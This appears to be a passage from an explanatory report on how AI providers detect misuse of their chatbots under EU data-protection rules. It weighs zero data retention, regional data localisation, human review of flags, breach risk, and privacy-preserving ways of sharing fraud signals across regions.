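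Zero data retention removes the request history even when all the accounts are in one country. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) explained that the company's existing safety checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. Anthropic had decided in June that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models. Since then, it has by default kept prompts to these models and their replies for 30 days, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that only appears across many requests.

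OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together on data retention since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented their approaches as opposites. As of November, some eligible businesses can temporarily use Anthropic's Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data with the customer (Anthropic's *Covered Models*).

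None of this changes much for the tester's personal chatbot account. OpenAI has never offered zero retention on its consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the data may be divided between companies instead of regions. OpenAI has no access to prompts that customers send to its models on Azure, so it cannot compare them with ChatGPT conversations. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's main AI platform, the retained data stay with that company.

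With open weights, the developer publishes the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer can't see users' prompts and has no accounts to close. Someone who builds a public service on such a model can still monitor that service with classifiers, but a criminal who runs the model privately has no reason to install them. Developers can build these classifiers with, for example, gpt-oss-safeguard, an openly available safety model (OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026)).

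### Who reviews the flag?

Dividing data by region also limits who can review it. Suppose a customer in Germany writes to a chatbot in Korean about computer security. The provider's Korean-speaking security specialists are in Seoul, but only employees in Europe may open the chat. A reviewer in Europe would have to rely on machine translation and would probably miss hints a native speaker would notice. Meaningful human involvement requires a competent reviewer, so if the provider bans the customer, a rule that protects her privacy could make the review of that ban worse.

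Dividing data by region also makes night shifts harder to avoid. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Teams in Dublin, San Francisco and Singapore can share those hours so that everyone works during the day. If each team may see only its own region's chats, each needs its own 4.2 people, some working nights, and the provider needs 12.6 for every specialism. A smaller provider would probably leave some flags until morning, which is serious if the software has already suspended the account.

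With zero retention, the conversation may no longer exist when a reviewer receives the flag. If the only entry for the tester in Lyon is "cyber misuse, high severity", the reviewer cannot find her client's written permission or check whether the classifier misunderstood her. A ban based on that entry would fail the information test and would probably count as solely automated, even if the reviewer considered it at length. The provider would also have trouble proving to a court that the ban was justified.

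It could ask for the missing text. OpenAI lets business customers share relevant material when they appeal. But if the tester uses the French software firm's app, the firm holds any copy of her chat and decides whether to share it. The firm may refuse because the chat contains other people's secrets.

### How good is the evidence on localisation and security?

The most systematic work on this subject is about protecting computer networks. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) examined how each control in ISO 27002, an international security standard, would be affected if personal data could not leave a country. They concluded that 13 of the 14 controls would suffer, all except physical security, such as locks and fences, which is local anyway.

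Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's reasoning about logs applies almost directly to the fraud ring. A security team looks for unusual patterns in account names, device numbers and network addresses, which are often personal data under EU law. If the team cannot combine this data across regions, it has fewer examples to learn from and may not recognise an attack that moves between countries. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo also expect a country that keeps data within its borders to lose access to the best security services, and its smaller companies to struggle to replace them.

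Transfer law can have this effect without any localisation law. After the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, the Portuguese data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using security services from the American company Cloudflare.

However, the figure of 13 out of 14 is the number of controls that would be affected and does not measure how badly. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo did not compare attacks in countries with and without localisation. They also drew on about 200 comments that companies and others sent to the EDPB about its transfer guidance, roughly a quarter of which raised localisation. Many of the commenters had a commercial interest in moving data freely, and Microsoft helped to fund the research. A companion article, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues,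 2024), applies a similar analysis to the methods of attackers and defenders.

The conclusion about comparing logs applies well to AI services, but the predicted size of the problem does not. This is because Swire and Kennedy-Mayo studied "hard" localisation, which bans data transfers entirely, while the GDPR only sets conditions for them.

A provider that cannot meet those conditions could still gather all its data in Europe, because the GDPR does not restrict imports. A team in Dublin could count all thirty accounts if American and Asian law let the provider send its data there. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call this the "black hole effect", since data can enter the region but not leave it. The team might still need a lawful way to transfer data before telling colleagues in Singapore which accounts to close. If a second region prohibited exports, no single team could see all the data.

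Swire and Kennedy-Mayo suggest that a country with localisation rules could let local staff pass a difficult case to experts abroad when this is necessary and proportionate. Such an exception would help with the Korean chat in Germany without giving anyone abroad a copy of the whole store.

### What does regional storage protect?

The ability to link accounts is also useful for surveillance. A system that can link thirty accounts to a fraud ring can also link a journalist to the private account she keeps separate from her work. A global store of chats, misuse scores and connections between people would be valuable to an intelligence agency. Hill's *The Growth of Data Localization Post Snowden* discusses how demands for local storage grew after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013.

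Searches for misuse also expose people who have done nothing wrong. The requests that Chinese companies passed on to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of those companies' users. Anthropic's investigators could see this material, although these users had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

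American law can reach data stored in Frankfurt, so local storage protects best against foreign governments when the company cannot decrypt the data. If only the customer holds the encryption key, an authority may have to go to the customer for readable text, but the provider still handles each request in readable form while the model answers it.

Dividing data by region has a mixed effect on breaches. Suppose a provider holds chats from 90 million people, and each data store has a 2% chance of being breached each year.

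| | One global store | Three stores of 30 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one break-in a year | 2% | About 6% |
| Chance of losing everyone's chats | 2% | Less than 0.001% |
| People exposed in an average year | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

Dividing the data makes a total loss very unlikely but a smaller breach more likely, and the average number of victims stays the same. This assumes that the break-ins are independent. If all three stores run the same software under the same administrators, one stolen password could open them all. Deleting chats sooner would reduce the damage in either case, so a provider worried about breaches should shorten its retention period before it builds more data centres.

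Swire and Kennedy-Mayo accept that fear of foreign surveillance can be genuine, but object that a general ban on transfers also stops exchanges unrelated to spying. Their objection is a good argument against a ban on sharing misuse signals, but a weaker one for copying everyone's conversations to another continent, because the provider may need very little of their content to find a misuse ring.

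### Can regions share a warning without the chats?

The least intrusive signal a region can share is a bare total. If three regions each report ten fraud flags in a day, those totals are usually not personal data, provided the group is too large to single anyone out. But headquarters cannot tell whether the thirty flags come from one fraud ring or from unrelated people.

Each region could instead compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the payment card behind a suspicious group of accounts and send it to a central counter with the number of accounts. If three regions each reported ten accounts with the same hash, the counter would add them up to thirty and alert all three regions. Local reviewers would then open the chats. This works only if the accounts share the hashed detail.

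The hash of a person's card is still personal data for the provider, because it is sent to find that customer again. Hashing also hides little from outsiders. An ordinary graphics card can compute more than a billion simple hashes a second, so someone with a list of email addresses can quickly test which ones match. Adding a secret key prevents this, but the provider has the key and can still run the test. The hash of a known piece of malware identifies a file, but it becomes personal data about a customer once the provider records who uploaded that file.

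The regions could hide their counts from each other using secure multi-party computation. In a simple version, each region splits its count into three random numbers, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two regions.

| | Europe receives | North America receives | Asia receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's ten accounts | 4 | 17 | −11 | 10 |
| North America's ten accounts | 25 | −8 | −7 | 10 |
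| Asia's ten accounts | −3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum each region publishes | 26 | 15 | −11 | 30 |

The published sums add up to thirty, enough for an alert, but Europe cannot tell how the other twenty accounts are divided between North America and Asia. The regions still need a code for the group they are counting, and each can look up its own members, so the result is still personal data for them. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo mention this technique and computation on encrypted data as possible remedies, but found that even sophisticated organisations had made little use of them.

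A language model could summarise a region's suspicious activity and replace names with codes before the summary leaves the region. The summaries could reveal connections that can't be found by matching payment cards, such as the same invented investment company appearing in all three regions. But a summary shares more about people's conversations than a hash does, and a detailed summary of the tester's work might identify her even without her name.

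In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that coded data remain personal for a sender that can reverse the code, but may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An EU agency had sent the consulting firm Deloitte coded comments from people affected by the failure of a Spanish bank. The summaries might therefore be anonymous for an outside researcher without the key. They probably would not be anonymous for a provider's American parent, because it can usually ask its Irish subsidiary who the customer is. Either way, the subsidiary must tell customers who receives the data, since it can identify those customers.

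The provider can also leave the chats where they are stored and run its detection software there. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of activity in that account and sends flags to the business, whose employees review them, so no one at Anthropic has to read the chats.

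A bank's own reviewer may judge a flag better than an outsider could, because she can ask the employee what he was doing. But she works for his employer, and he could lose his job over a false flag. Anthropic's enforcement systems also still apply to these customers, so review by a bank employee does not guarantee that a human will make every decision about access.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends the company only the type and severity of a problem, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement. An alert about a large company's account is not necessarily personal data, but one that points to a particular employee or to a freelancer who trades under her own name is personal data. The chats remain personal data, and running the detector on them requires a lawful basis. But if the detector runs in Frankfurt and sends only the alert to California, the provider transfers a few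 words instead of a month of conversations.

Storing data with each customer could split it into many more separate stores than dividing it by region did. If the ring ran ten accounts with stolen passwords from each of three companies, each company's store would again show only ten. OpenAI would receive three fraud alerts, but their type and severity would not show that the same people were behind them. The provider would need to add a hash or some other connecting detail, which would make the alerts more useful but also more personal. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about such systems, OpenAI engineer Tetali also lists appeals and incident handling among the problems they raise.

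OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that criminals can use several providers at once. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and make profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and published the apps' names and web domains, which identify an operation but usually not a person. A network address can be personal data if someone can link it to an individual, and a customer's name or email address always is.

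The company that receives such details needs its own lawful basis for using them, and a fraud accusation against a named person may also fall under the GDPR's restrictions on data about offences. The recipient's safest course is to treat a warning as a reason to check its own logs. If a second provider automatically closes every account on the first one's list, the listing plays much the same role as SCHUFA's credit score and may itself be a decision under Article 22. The tester could then lose access to several chatbots because one classifier mislabelled a single job.
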